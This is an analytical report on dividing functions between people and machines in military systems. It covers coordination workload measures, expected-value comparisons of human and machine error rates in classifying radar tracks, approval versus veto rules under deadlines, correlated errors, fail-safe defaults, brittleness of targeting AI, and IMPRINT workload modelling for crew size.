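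The objection also affects the table of five options. "Human approval" could mean a screen with a label and a button, or one that also shows the camera picture and how uncertain the label is. Both designs give the human the same function, but their error rates could be very different. Each score therefore applies to a particular design, and a poor score for human approval may only reflect a bad display. The trade space can still be useful, but each option should specify how the parties support each other as well as which one performs each function.

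The evidence that the method produces better systems is suggestive but not conclusive. Johnson's institute used it to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and won. We can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill. Interdependence analysis also doesn't produce scores. According to *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025), design frameworks of this kind are qualitative or static, so they don't capture how coordination changes over time. The paper offers a simulation toolkit for modeling those changes.

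### Measuring the work that an allocation creates

Feigh and Pritchett describe the same problem in a way that is easier to quantify. They distinguish taskwork, the work the mission itself requires, from teamwork, the extra work of coordinating when several parties share the mission. Every allocation of taskwork creates some teamwork, and each party must be able to handle all the work it receives, including coordination.

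Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, turned this into measures of eight possible problems. An analyst can take most of these measures from a simulation or from observing real work.

| Problem | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|
| Workload | Actions demanded of the person, and periods when they exceed the person's capacity |
| Mismatched responsibility and authority | Functions that the machine performs but the person answers for, and the monitoring this creates |
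| Incoherent allocation | The share of functions that belong wholly to one party, and cases where both try to set the same value |
| Interruption | How often the machine interrupts the person |
| Boundary conditions | Time the machine spends outside its design limits or failing to reach its targets |
| Unstable work | The share of actions that the person could not foresee, or could not time |
| Poor adaptation to context | Ways of working that the allocation does not support, such as reacting quickly when plans change |
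| Poor mission performance | Results such as time taken, fuel used and restrictions broken |

The simulations behind these measures concern airliners, not military aircraft. Eric Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, reported them to NASA on behalf of a Georgia Tech team that included Kim, Pritchett and Feigh. (He is not the Johnson of interdependence analysis.) The team modelled a descent towards Los Angeles as a long list of actions, each with a duration, a party to perform it, and the information it used or changed. They compared four allocations:

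- Highly automated: air traffic control sends instructions straight to the aircraft's computer.
- Mostly automated: the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer.
- Mixed: the pilot sets the targets for height and speed, and the computer manages the route.
- Mostly manual: the pilot chooses all the targets, and the autopilot follows them.

The team ran each allocation through ten scenarios, including late descents, changes of route and unexpected tailwinds. They also varied how carefully the simulated pilot monitored the aircraft and how many actions the pilot could handle at once, which made 360 flights. The action counts below are averages from the flights in which the pilot's capacity was effectively unlimited.

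| Allocation | Pilot actions per flight | Mismatched functions | Functions held wholly by one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 3 | 67% |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 2 | 71% |
| Mixed | 902 | 1 | 67% |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 0 | 76% |

The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most to do, because it combined the monitoring of an automated cockpit with the button-pressing of a manual one. The mostly manual allocation dominates it on these three measures. The highly automated allocation stays on the frontier only because, before rounding, it averaged 0.3 fewer actions than the mostly automated one, a difference too small to matter. The other five measures could bring either option back into consideration. The number of actions in the two automated allocations did not differ statistically significantly from the number in the mostly manual one, so the simulation gives little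 evidence that automating more of the descent leaves the pilot with less to do. Most of the pilot's actions in the automated allocations were monitoring.

That result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The team assumed that a person who answers for a machine's work will monitor it, and included the monitoring actions in each allocation. The simulation therefore calculates the work an allocation requires of a pilot, not what real pilots do. The mismatch counts also depend on the assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for heading, speed and rate of descent. If the pilot is responsible for them, the mostly manual allocation has three mismatches instead of none. As Eric Johnson acknowledges, the percentages in the last column depend on how the analysts divided the work into 21 functions, so they are useful for comparing allocations within one model but mean little by themselves.

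Counting the coordination still shows effects on workload that a designer would miss by using the five-option table or by adding up the workload of each function separately. Giving a pilot another function may add less work than expected if the pilot already performs some of its actions for other reasons. Taking a function away may reduce the workload less than expected, because the pilot may then have to look for information that performing the function used to provide.

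Pritchett and colleagues warn that the eight measures can conflict and that analysts need to examine them together. Some measures detect different causes of similar trouble, so combining all eight in a weighted sum risks counting the same trouble several times. The measures are probably more useful for diagnosis, or as limits. A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine used Feigh and Pritchett's work for diagnosis in teams of people and autonomous weapons, pairing well-known problems with design changes that might solve them.

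The most worrying result for a military designer came from the flights in which the pilot could handle only a few actions at once. The team had given most monitoring a low priority, so an overloaded pilot postponed or interrupted it first, and the most monitoring was lost in the highly automated allocations. If real operators have the same priorities, they will stop checking the machine when they are busiest, and an allocation that relies on those checks for its low error rate will not achieve that rate.

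## How are performance and the risk of error compared between a person and a machine?

A person or machine sorting radar tracks can make two kinds of error, and a single "chance of serious error", like the one in the air base example, covers only one of them. A miss is a hostile track labeled harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless track labeled hostile. If the system fires because of a false alarm, that is a false engagement. The hit rate is the share of hostile tracks labeled correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tracks labeled hostile. A machine may have both a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate than a person, so that neither is better on both measures.

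Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. The analyst estimates how often each misses a dangerous condition or raises a false alarm, how common the condition is, and the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones. The analyst then assigns the decision to whichever has the higher expected value, meaning the better average result over many cases.

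For radar tracks, let *p* be the share that are hostile, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The average cost per track is then

*p*(1 − *H*) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*)*F* × cost of a false engagement

where each cost includes the benefit lost by not deciding correctly. Suppose a machine has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, and a person has 0.90 and 0.01. These figures are invented. In 1,000 tracks they produce the following errors:

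| Hostile tracks | Decider | Misses | False engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | Machine | 1 | 38 |
| 50 (5%) | Person | 5 | 9.5 |
| 300 (30%) | Machine | 6 | 28 |
| 300 (30%) | Person | 30 | 7 |

When 5% of tracks are hostile, choosing the machine prevents 4 misses and adds 28.5 false engagements. It is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 28.5/4, or about 7.1, times as much as a false engagement. When 30% are hostile, the machine prevents 24 misses and adds 21 false engagements, so the threshold falls to about 0.88. In general, the threshold is

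(1 − *p*)/*p* × (machine's extra false-alarm rate)/(machine's extra hit rate)

Neither decider's performance changes between the two cases. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, as might be true on a quiet border, the threshold is about 375. So the same equipment could justify one allocation in peacetime and another during an attack. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that when hazards are rare, designers who keep a warning system's misses low get many false alarms, and operators may start ignoring the warnings.

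As with the weights at the air base, rough estimates of the harm from each kind of error are enough if they clearly fall on one side of the threshold. But the harm varies from track to track, since a false engagement might destroy a cheap drone or an airliner, and the law may forbid trading some errors for others. The percentage of correct decisions can't replace these estimates because it counts all errors equally. When 5% of tracks are hostile, the person makes 14.5 errors per 1,000 tracks and the machine makes 39, so the person would rank higher on accuracy however harmful a miss was.

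Comparing one pair of rates per decider can also mislead, because a machine's rates depend on how much evidence its designers require before it labels a track hostile. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for this problem, models the evidence from hostile and harmless tracks as two overlapping bell curves, with a threshold separating the labels. If the curves have equal width, the designers of this machine could raise its threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the person's 1%, and it would still catch about 93% of hostile tracks, more than the person would.

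The threshold with the lowest average harm follows from the same inputs. The decider should label a track hostile when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* × (harm from a false engagement)/(harm from a miss) times as likely to come from a hostile track as from a harmless one. If 5% of tracks are hostile (*p* = 0.05) and a miss is five times as harmful as a false engagement, the evidence must be at least 3.8 times as likely. Analysts should set the machine to this threshold before comparing it with a person. A person's threshold is harder to adjust, though orders and training presumably shift it.

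### When both must agree

When a person must approve each engagement, the system engages only if the machine and the person both classify the track as hostile. If their judgements are independent, the pair's hit rate is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 and its false-alarm rate is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. Among 1,000 tracks, 50 of them hostile, that means an average of 5.9 misses and 0.38 false engagements. Engaging when either one classifies the track as hostile would instead give an average of 0.1 misses and about 47 false engagements.

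| Cost of a miss relative to a false engagement (5% hostile) | Cheapest rule on average |
|---|---|
| Below about 7.7 | Both must agree |
| About 7.7 to 10.1 | Machine alone |
| Above about 10.1 | Either is enough |

The person alone never has the lowest cost, whatever the share of hostile tracks. At a cost ratio of 6, an analyst who compared only the person and the machine would choose the person and miss a better option.

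These gains disappear if the person approves every proposal the machine makes. The hit rate returns to 0.98 and the false-alarm rate to 0.04, so the person adds only delay. Even if the operator examines half of the proposals and approves the rest without checking, false engagements rise from 0.38 to about 19 per 1,000 tracks. Experiments on over-reliance are needed to measure how often operators approve proposals unchecked.

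Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's label is known. If the operator always approves, the label fully determines the action and the share is 0. For the independent checker in the example, it is about a third. In their own analysis of a weapon that classifies targets, they found that the human share is often low even when people have major functions.

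Multiplying the two false-alarm rates assumes that the machine's errors and the person's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the person judges 1% of all harmless tracks to be hostile, but 10% of those the machine misclassifies. The joint false-alarm rate is then 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, ten times the rate under independence. At worst, the machine misclassifies every harmless track that the person does, and requiring the machine's agreement prevents none of the person's false engagements.

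An operator and an algorithm may make errors on the same cases, even when they work independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a similar problem in software. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for every version. In air defence, a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, flying low and fast towards a base, might deceive an operator and an algorithm for the same reasons.

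Amoei and colleagues describe an audit for doctors and language models that testers could also use on recorded radar tracks. The person judges each case before seeing the machine's answer, the machine judges it separately, and the testers count the cases that both get wrong. In their invented example, the doctor errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

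Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest limiting shared errors to 1.2 times the level expected if errors were independent. Even for a pair whose errors really were independent, only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases would show convincingly that the pair met this limit, compared with 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

Errors can also overlap because person and machine rely on the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines a machine's evidence with their own. Someone who treats shared evidence as independent counts it twice. By the paper's formula, if such a person gives the machine's advice full weight and already knows 80% of its evidence, they do worse with the machine than without it unless its evidence is at least 60% as informative as their own. In part of the range below 60%,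 a more capable machine makes the pair less accurate.

Kong and colleagues also fitted the model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. With the stronger of the two AI models, the AI alone would have outperformed the person and AI together. Quiz questions are very different from radar tracks, so the mechanism is more useful to a military analyst than the figures.

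A missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may illustrate the risk of checking a decision against the same evidence used to make it. Air Force Times relayed a CNN report, based on sources briefed on preliminary findings, that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A second analyst consulting the same records would probably have confirmed the target. The Decoder describes a proposed automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would at least use different evidence. Douer and Meyer justify their assumption of independence with the example of a person and a machine examining different properties of a target, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. An operator with a camera is therefore probably a better check on a radar algorithm than an operator with a second radar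 screen.

### Deadlines and defaults

None of these calculations limits the person's time, and Douer and Meyer's model also leaves out time. With a deadline, the choice between human approval and human veto can determine the result. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the system holds fire under approval but acts on the machine's label under veto.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 tracks, 50 of them hostile, if the checks the operator does finish are as good as before.

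| Checks finished in time | Approval: misses | Approval: false engagements | Veto: misses | Veto: false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 19.1 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 36.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 26.7 |
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 1 | 38 |

With unlimited time, requiring operator approval leads to less total harm than using the machine alone, as long as a miss is less than 7.7 times as harmful as a false engagement. If the operator finishes only 70% of checks, that threshold drops to about 2.1. Average decision time doesn't reveal this problem, because an operator who averages 20 seconds can still exceed a 25-second limit on three tracks in ten. The slow tracks are probably the ambiguous ones, where a check is most valuable.

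Approval and veto differ only on tracks where the operator is late, when the system follows the machine's label under veto and does nothing under approval. How often the operator is late therefore affects the size of the difference between them, but not which is better. If 5% of tracks are hostile, veto is better when a miss is more than about 0.78 times as bad as a false engagement.

The analyst should estimate the share of hostile tracks among the late ones, not among all tracks, because operators fall behind when the sky is crowded, and the share then depends on what is crowding it. If missiles are crowding it, most of the late tracks are hostile and the case for veto is strong. If friendly aircraft are returning together from a raid and only 0.5% of the late tracks are hostile, a miss would have to be about 8 times as bad as a false engagement to justify veto.

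A broken radio link has the same effect as a missed deadline. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three possible defaults for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its controllers:

- Fail-safe: it attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- Fail-dangerous: it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.
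- Fail-deadly: it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

An enemy who knows the default can exploit it. Jamming a fail-safe vehicle protects any target that people haven't yet authorised, while jamming a fail-deadly one lets the enemy choose when to remove human control.

People can use the time a faster machine saves to check its output. In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025, excerpted by ThreatBeat). If staff had the same 16 minutes but used the AI tools to generate plans, they could spend nearly all of that time looking for the bad ones.

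The saving disappears if commanders use the speed to handle more targets. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for combining intelligence and proposing targets. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reported that it went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models. At ten minutes per target, checking them all would take 104 eight-hour shifts a day instead of 21. According to Manson, the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

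### What an average hides

Two weapons with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm when they fail. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the weapon's power, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, and on the delay before someone intervenes.

Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same sensor and algorithm to home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has more opportunity to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical reusable drone that needed approval for each shot would be limited much like the HARM. If it didn't need approval, it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran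 out of missiles.

The expected-value formula can account for a fault that causes several false engagements if the analyst counts the harm per fault instead of treating every false alarm as one engagement. For example, if a launcher fires every 10 seconds and its crew need two minutes to notice a fault and stop it, one fault causes 12 false engagements. A crew that had to approve each shot could stop after the first.

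Software adds a further problem, because every copy has the same flaws. Imagine 100 launchers, each with a 1% chance during a campaign of a fault that destroys one friendly aircraft. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing ten or more aircraft is less than one in ten million. If all the launchers share one flaw, there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is one aircraft in both cases, so comparing expected losses would rate the two fleets as equal, even though losing 100 aircraft at once could lose the war.

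People are less likely to fail in this way, according to Scharre, because thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. This is probably the best argument for keeping people in an allocation even when a machine performs better on average. But the argument is weaker for operators who share training, doctrine and displays, because they are less diverse. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised the whole Patriot air defence community for "trusting the system without question".

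A shared system can also spread one fault among many human deciders. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and an official said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Replacing them may well have improved the average analysis, but it also removed separate systems whose disagreement might have exposed an error.

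An average over test cases can also mislead when an enemy chooses the cases the machine will face. Suppose the machine hits 98% of aircraft in tests and misses only those that fly slowly along a valley. If an enemy discovers this and sends every aircraft that way, the hit rate will fall to zero without any change in the software. Scharre lists feeding a system false data and exploiting its predictable behaviour among the ways to cause such failures. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, warn that an enemy could try to fool even a standard test for detecting deception. People have exploitable habits too, but an enemy can't count on every operator having the same ones.

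Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value. These problems require at least one such criterion, for example a hard limit on the damage a single fault can cause. Designers could meet that limit by requiring the crew to renew permission after every few shots, or by running different software on different launchers. Either measure would probably make average performance somewhat worse, and the trade-space analysis should show by how much.

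### Where the error rates come from

Most error rates come from trials, and brittleness can make them useless in other conditions. In 2021, an Air Force general described an experimental missile-recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. Its original data came from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had reported 90% confidence, which would have badly misled an operator who used that figure to decide which labels to check. Collecting better data is difficult because enemy missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

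Maven's published figures show a similar drop. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current system. They also can't be used in the expected-value formula, because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms and the source gives no bad-weather figure for analysts.

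Newer work is meant to cover a wider range of conditions. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes Army software that developers train on images from varied environments so that it can find camouflaged targets. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. These trials should give better estimates of its performance than laboratory tests can, although an enemy may use camouflage that is not in the training images.

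A trial may also measure the wrong decision. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports a survivor's account that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. A test of vehicle detection would count Maven's result as correct, but if the survivor is right, treating the vehicle as hostile was a false alarm. To compare people and machines on decisions to attack, an analyst needs error rates for judging whether a vehicle is hostile. These are much harder to obtain because someone has to establish who was in the vehicle.

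Rare errors are hard to measure even in perfect test conditions. To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 harmless tracks without an error. Without that much data, people rely on judgement, and their estimates can differ widely. Scharre recounts that after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of a fatal failure as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which was closer to the engineers' estimate.

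An error rate also means little until the analyst knows its denominator. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation around one in a million or lower. The formula uses the rate per observation. Scharre warns that such small rates make a weapon seem safer than it is. For example, a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would make about 100 such attacks in a million encounters.

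Analysts can deal with some of this uncertainty by recalculating the threshold with worse rates. If enemy decoys raised the machine's false-alarm rate from 4% to 10%, a miss would have to be about 21 times as bad as a false engagement, instead of 7.1, before the machine was the better choice when 5% of contacts are hostile. If its hit rate also fell to 90%, the person would be the better choice however bad a miss was relative to a false engagement. Analysts also need to try worse rates for the person, since a tired crew under fire may do much worse than volunteers on a test range. American commanders don't yet have even a rough version of this calculation for their uncrewed aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues write that commanders have no means of judging how much risk they take on by using these aircraft. They add that the Army still assesses the readiness of Patriot units by maintenance and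 equipment replacement, without evaluating the algorithms that identify the targets.

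## How is an operator's workload predicted before the system exists?

Error rates and most workload measurements come from trials with working equipment, but designers have to decide how many seats a vehicle will have before there is any equipment to try. The US Army predicts workload at this stage with IMPRINT (the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), a program that simulates a crew carrying out a mission in a vehicle that may not have been built. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes how designers used a related tool to model the nine-person bridge crew of a Navy destroyer, and then three ways of dividing the work between a crew of three and more automation.

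An analyst starts by splitting the mission into tasks and entering who does each one, how long it takes and which tasks can follow it. These tasks form a network, drawn as boxes joined by arrows. *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness* (Mitchell and Samms, 2009) shows part of a network whose tasks include evaluating a threat, selecting an evasive manoeuvre, executing it and re-engaging the autopilot. At a branch, the IMPRINT program picks one path using probabilities the analyst sets, so the crew might take evasive action in 30% of runs. The program also draws each task's duration from a range, because people vary, and the analyst averages the results of many runs.

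The analyst then rates how much each task demands of four channels: vision, hearing, thought and movement. Ratings run from 0 to 7, and each has a description. For vision, noticing that an image has appeared rates 1.0, reading a symbol 5.9, and continuous scanning, searching or monitoring 7.0. The Army first used these scales in the 1980s for a planned light helicopter. The tool is based on the theory that people have a limited capacity for each kind of mental work, so two tasks interfere most when both are difficult and need the same channel.

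### One minute of a commander's work

In the example below, a vehicle's commander is also its gunner. The tasks and times are invented, but the ratings come from the original scales as Mitchell reproduces them.

| Task | Seconds | Vision | Hearing | Thought | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for targets with a movable sight | 0–60 | 7.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Listen to a radio message giving a location | 10–25 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
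| Find the location on a map display | 20–40 | 5.0 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Acknowledge the message | 40–45 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

IMPRINT adds the ratings in each channel for all tasks under way at the same time, so a channel's total can exceed 7.

| Seconds | Tasks under way | Vision | Hearing | Thought | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Search | 7.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 13.3 |
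| 10–20 | Search, listen | 7.0 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 23.5 |
| 20–25 | Search, listen, map | 12.0 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 4.8 | 35.3 |
| 25–40 | Search, map | 12.0 | 0 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 25.1 |
| 40–45 | Search, acknowledge | 7.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| 45–60 | Search | 7.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 13.3 |

An analyst who saw this five-second peak might simplify one of the three tasks, automate it, or give it to another crew member.

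The simpler version of IMPRINT lets its simulated commander do all three tasks at full speed however high the total rises, although nobody can look through a sight and at a map at once. A more detailed version adds penalties for conflict. The analyst rates each conflict from 0 (no interference) to 1 (total conflict), and when two tasks share a channel, the penalty is that value times their combined demand. If the sight and the map have a conflict value of 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × 12.0 = 9.6, and the peak becomes 44.9. Conflicts in the other channels would raise it further.

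The analyst also sets a threshold for overload. With a threshold of 40, the figure Mitchell uses as an example, the commander is overloaded for those five seconds. The analyst has to choose what an overloaded person does:

- carry on with everything (the default);
- leave out the new task;
- finish the current tasks before starting the new one;
- interrupt the current tasks and return to them when workload falls;
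- hand the new task to another person or a machine;
- hand over the current tasks instead.

These choices largely determine the performance the model predicts. If the commander interrupts the search to do the map work, nobody looks for targets during that time. If the commander skips the map work, the search continues but the platoon may drive to the wrong place.

The threshold is also a judgement, and raising it from 40 to 45 would remove every overload from the same minute. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, suggest running a baseline and the proposed design through the same scenario, then using the baseline to set thresholds for each operator and each part of the scenario. The comparison shows whether the new job is harder than the old one, which is useful if crews could cope with the old one.

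Mitchell warns that the totals are only ordinal: they rank moments by workload but do not measure how much the workload differs. A total of 40 does not mean twice the workload of 20. Analysts therefore shouldn't put these totals into a weighted sum like the one for the air base, which counts every point of workload equally. It is safer to compare how long each allocation keeps someone above the threshold, provided the analyst tries several thresholds.

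### Do the predictions match real crews?

Once a simulator or prototype exists, testers can measure workload directly. The simplest way is to ask people, for example with NASA-TLX, a widely used questionnaire on which they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Testers can also add a second task, such as mental arithmetic, to see how much capacity a person has left. This works in a laboratory, but in realistic trials people may find the extra task annoying and stop doing it, so testers prefer one that belongs to the job, such as remembering radio call signs. Heart rate, eye movements and electrical activity in the brain also provide evidence of workload.

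All three can diverge from performance. Mitchell notes that people may report a high workload, or show physical signs of one, but still do the job well because they find ways to cope. Testers therefore need to record errors and delays alongside any measure of workload.

In the late 1990s, researchers compared IMPRINT and two other models, one British and one Canadian, with data from two experiments at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. In preliminary results, IMPRINT's predictions correlated with the participants' own ratings, and it correctly predicted the differences between experimental conditions. Mitchell, whose laboratory developed IMPRINT, wrote that this proved the tool could give valid predictions, which is a strong conclusion from a preliminary analysis of two experiments.

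A test in May 2008 had more mixed results. *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) describes how six soldiers in two three-person crews carried out eight simulated missions. Their vehicle was the Mounted Combat System, part of Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a family of networked vehicles. IMPRINT's predictions of how long radio messages would take to speak had a correlation of 0.649 with the actual times and accounted for about 42% of the variation.

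Earlier IMPRINT models had also predicted that soldiers would make mistakes when they used the radio while following the battle on a map, and they did. One platoon leader missed a location in a message because he was already looking for another on the map. He then gave his platoon the wrong coordinates and missed another message while trying to work out the right ones.

However, the same platoon leader reported that he had enough time for his tasks throughout. The platoon sergeant gave similar ratings, although he missed a roadside bomb and several messages, crashed a drone into a tree and fell asleep during one mission. He made most of his errors while controlling the drone alongside other work, which suggests overload, but boredom could explain some of them. The ratings could not resolve this because soldiers gave them only when testers paused the simulation to collect other data. As a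 result, the researchers often did not know which tasks a rating referred to, and they had too few ratings to correlate with the predicted workload.

The test therefore supports using IMPRINT to find combinations of tasks that lead to errors, but it doesn't support any particular threshold. A field trial with real vehicles provides better evidence that workload matters to the outcome of a fight. *Assessment of Workload in a Field Environment*, by Sams and Christ, studied four crews of the Bradley, the Army's tracked infantry carrier, and found that higher measured workload went with lower force effectiveness. Commanders in the trial also passed some of their tasks to the gunner and driver, so an analyst who assumes that everyone keeps to the planned allocation may predict workload peaks for the wrong crew member.

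A prediction also depends on the task times that the analyst enters, which often come from experts when the vehicle has not been built. In *Crew Performance Requirements for Emerging Armor Weapons Systems*, Campbell, Taylor and Campbell (1982) asked tank experts about an experimental vehicle that they knew only from descriptions. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of crews who had used it. But where real task times were available for comparison, the experts tended to overestimate, most of all for the shortest tasks. In a task network, overestimated times make tasks overlap too much, so this error would exaggerate the peaks in predicted workload.

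### Why an automated task still takes effort

Automating one of the tasks in a workload peak may not lower the peak. Kennedy (2005) argued in *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions* that the automation planned for the Future Combat Systems vehicles changed soldiers' work, often in unintended ways, rather than relieving them of tasks. One possible reason is that searching and monitoring both rate 7.0 for vision on the rating scale, so a commander who watches a computer search for targets has the same visual workload as before.

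Leaving the search to the computer and waiting for an alert reduces the commander's workload more. Suppose that an alert takes six seconds to deal with. The commander hears a tone (1.0 for hearing), inspects a picture (4.0 for vision), judges whether it shows a target (4.6 for thought) and presses a button (2.2 for movement). Most of the minute is now easier. But if the alert sounds at 20 seconds, it coincides with the radio message and the map, and the workload values add up to 33.8. If the picture and the map also have a conflict value of 0.8, looking at both adds a penalty of 0.8 × 9.0 = 7.2. The total is then 41.0, so the commander is still overloaded for the same five seconds as before.

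A designer could have the software hold back alerts while the commander is busy, but this might delay an alert about a real target. The commander would also have to know that the software may have found something even when it has not sent an alert.

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a general trade-off of this kind between an automated system's competence (how well it behaves across the situations it meets), the operator's workload, and the system's unpredictability to the operator. An operator can get a given level of competence by spending effort instructing and supervising the machine, or by leaving more to the machine and being less sure what it will do. The commander could tell the target-finding software which areas to search, which vehicles to report and when to withhold reports. Software that sets its own priorities removes this work, but the commander may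 not know which hillside it has stopped searching.

Miller and Parasuraman's remedy was to let operators delegate as a sports team does when someone calls a play. The team has rehearsed the details, so a short instruction is enough. This moves much of the effort to planning and training, when there is usually more time, but it helps less when nobody has prepared a play for the situation. A trade-space analysis should score unpredictability separately because IMPRINT's totals do not include it. Two designs with the same predicted workload may differ greatly in how much they surprise their crews.

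### Two soldiers or three?

The Army has studied for more than forty years whether two soldiers can operate an armoured vehicle that would normally need three. A smaller crew allows a smaller, cheaper vehicle that is harder to hit, and it puts fewer lives at risk. Campbell and colleagues planned extensive field comparisons using a 19-ton test vehicle that two or three soldiers could operate. Other tests of the vehicle took priority, and the only comparison they ran on it was a driving test with two crews. They relied mainly on the opinions of 55 experienced tank crewmen, along with a review of earlier work. They concluded that three soldiers might be ample in a well-automated vehicle, and perhaps better than four, but the crewmen thought two would be too few.

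In 2003, Mitchell and three other researchers carried out a trade study of two- and three-soldier crews for the Mounted Combat System and other Future Combat Systems vehicles. Mitchell and colleagues recall that the modelling predicted the lowest workload for the gunner, whose main job is to scan for targets. Results from the 2008 test matched this prediction. One gunner reported that he had nothing to do for all or part of four missions, and the researchers thought he probably felt busier in two others because he was controlling a ground robot.

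The gunner's job is harder to merge with another than this suggests, because scanning is continuous and overlaps with everything else the same person does, as it did in the commander's minute. The crews in the laboratory's 2008 test still had three soldiers, which suggests that the argument for two had not been accepted. The Army later cancelled Future Combat Systems, so nobody could check the predictions against a finished vehicle.

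In July 2020, a draft Army requirement for the Bradley's replacement specified a two-soldier crew, Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* reported. The Army had not demanded this a year earlier. As evidence that two soldiers might be enough, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the modernisation of armoured vehicles, cited computer models and field tests in Colorado. In those tests, modified Bradleys with only a gunner and a driver had moved around obstacles, watched for threats and engaged targets. A "virtual crewmember" would share the work by spotting possible targets and pointing the gun, while a human would still decide whether to fire.

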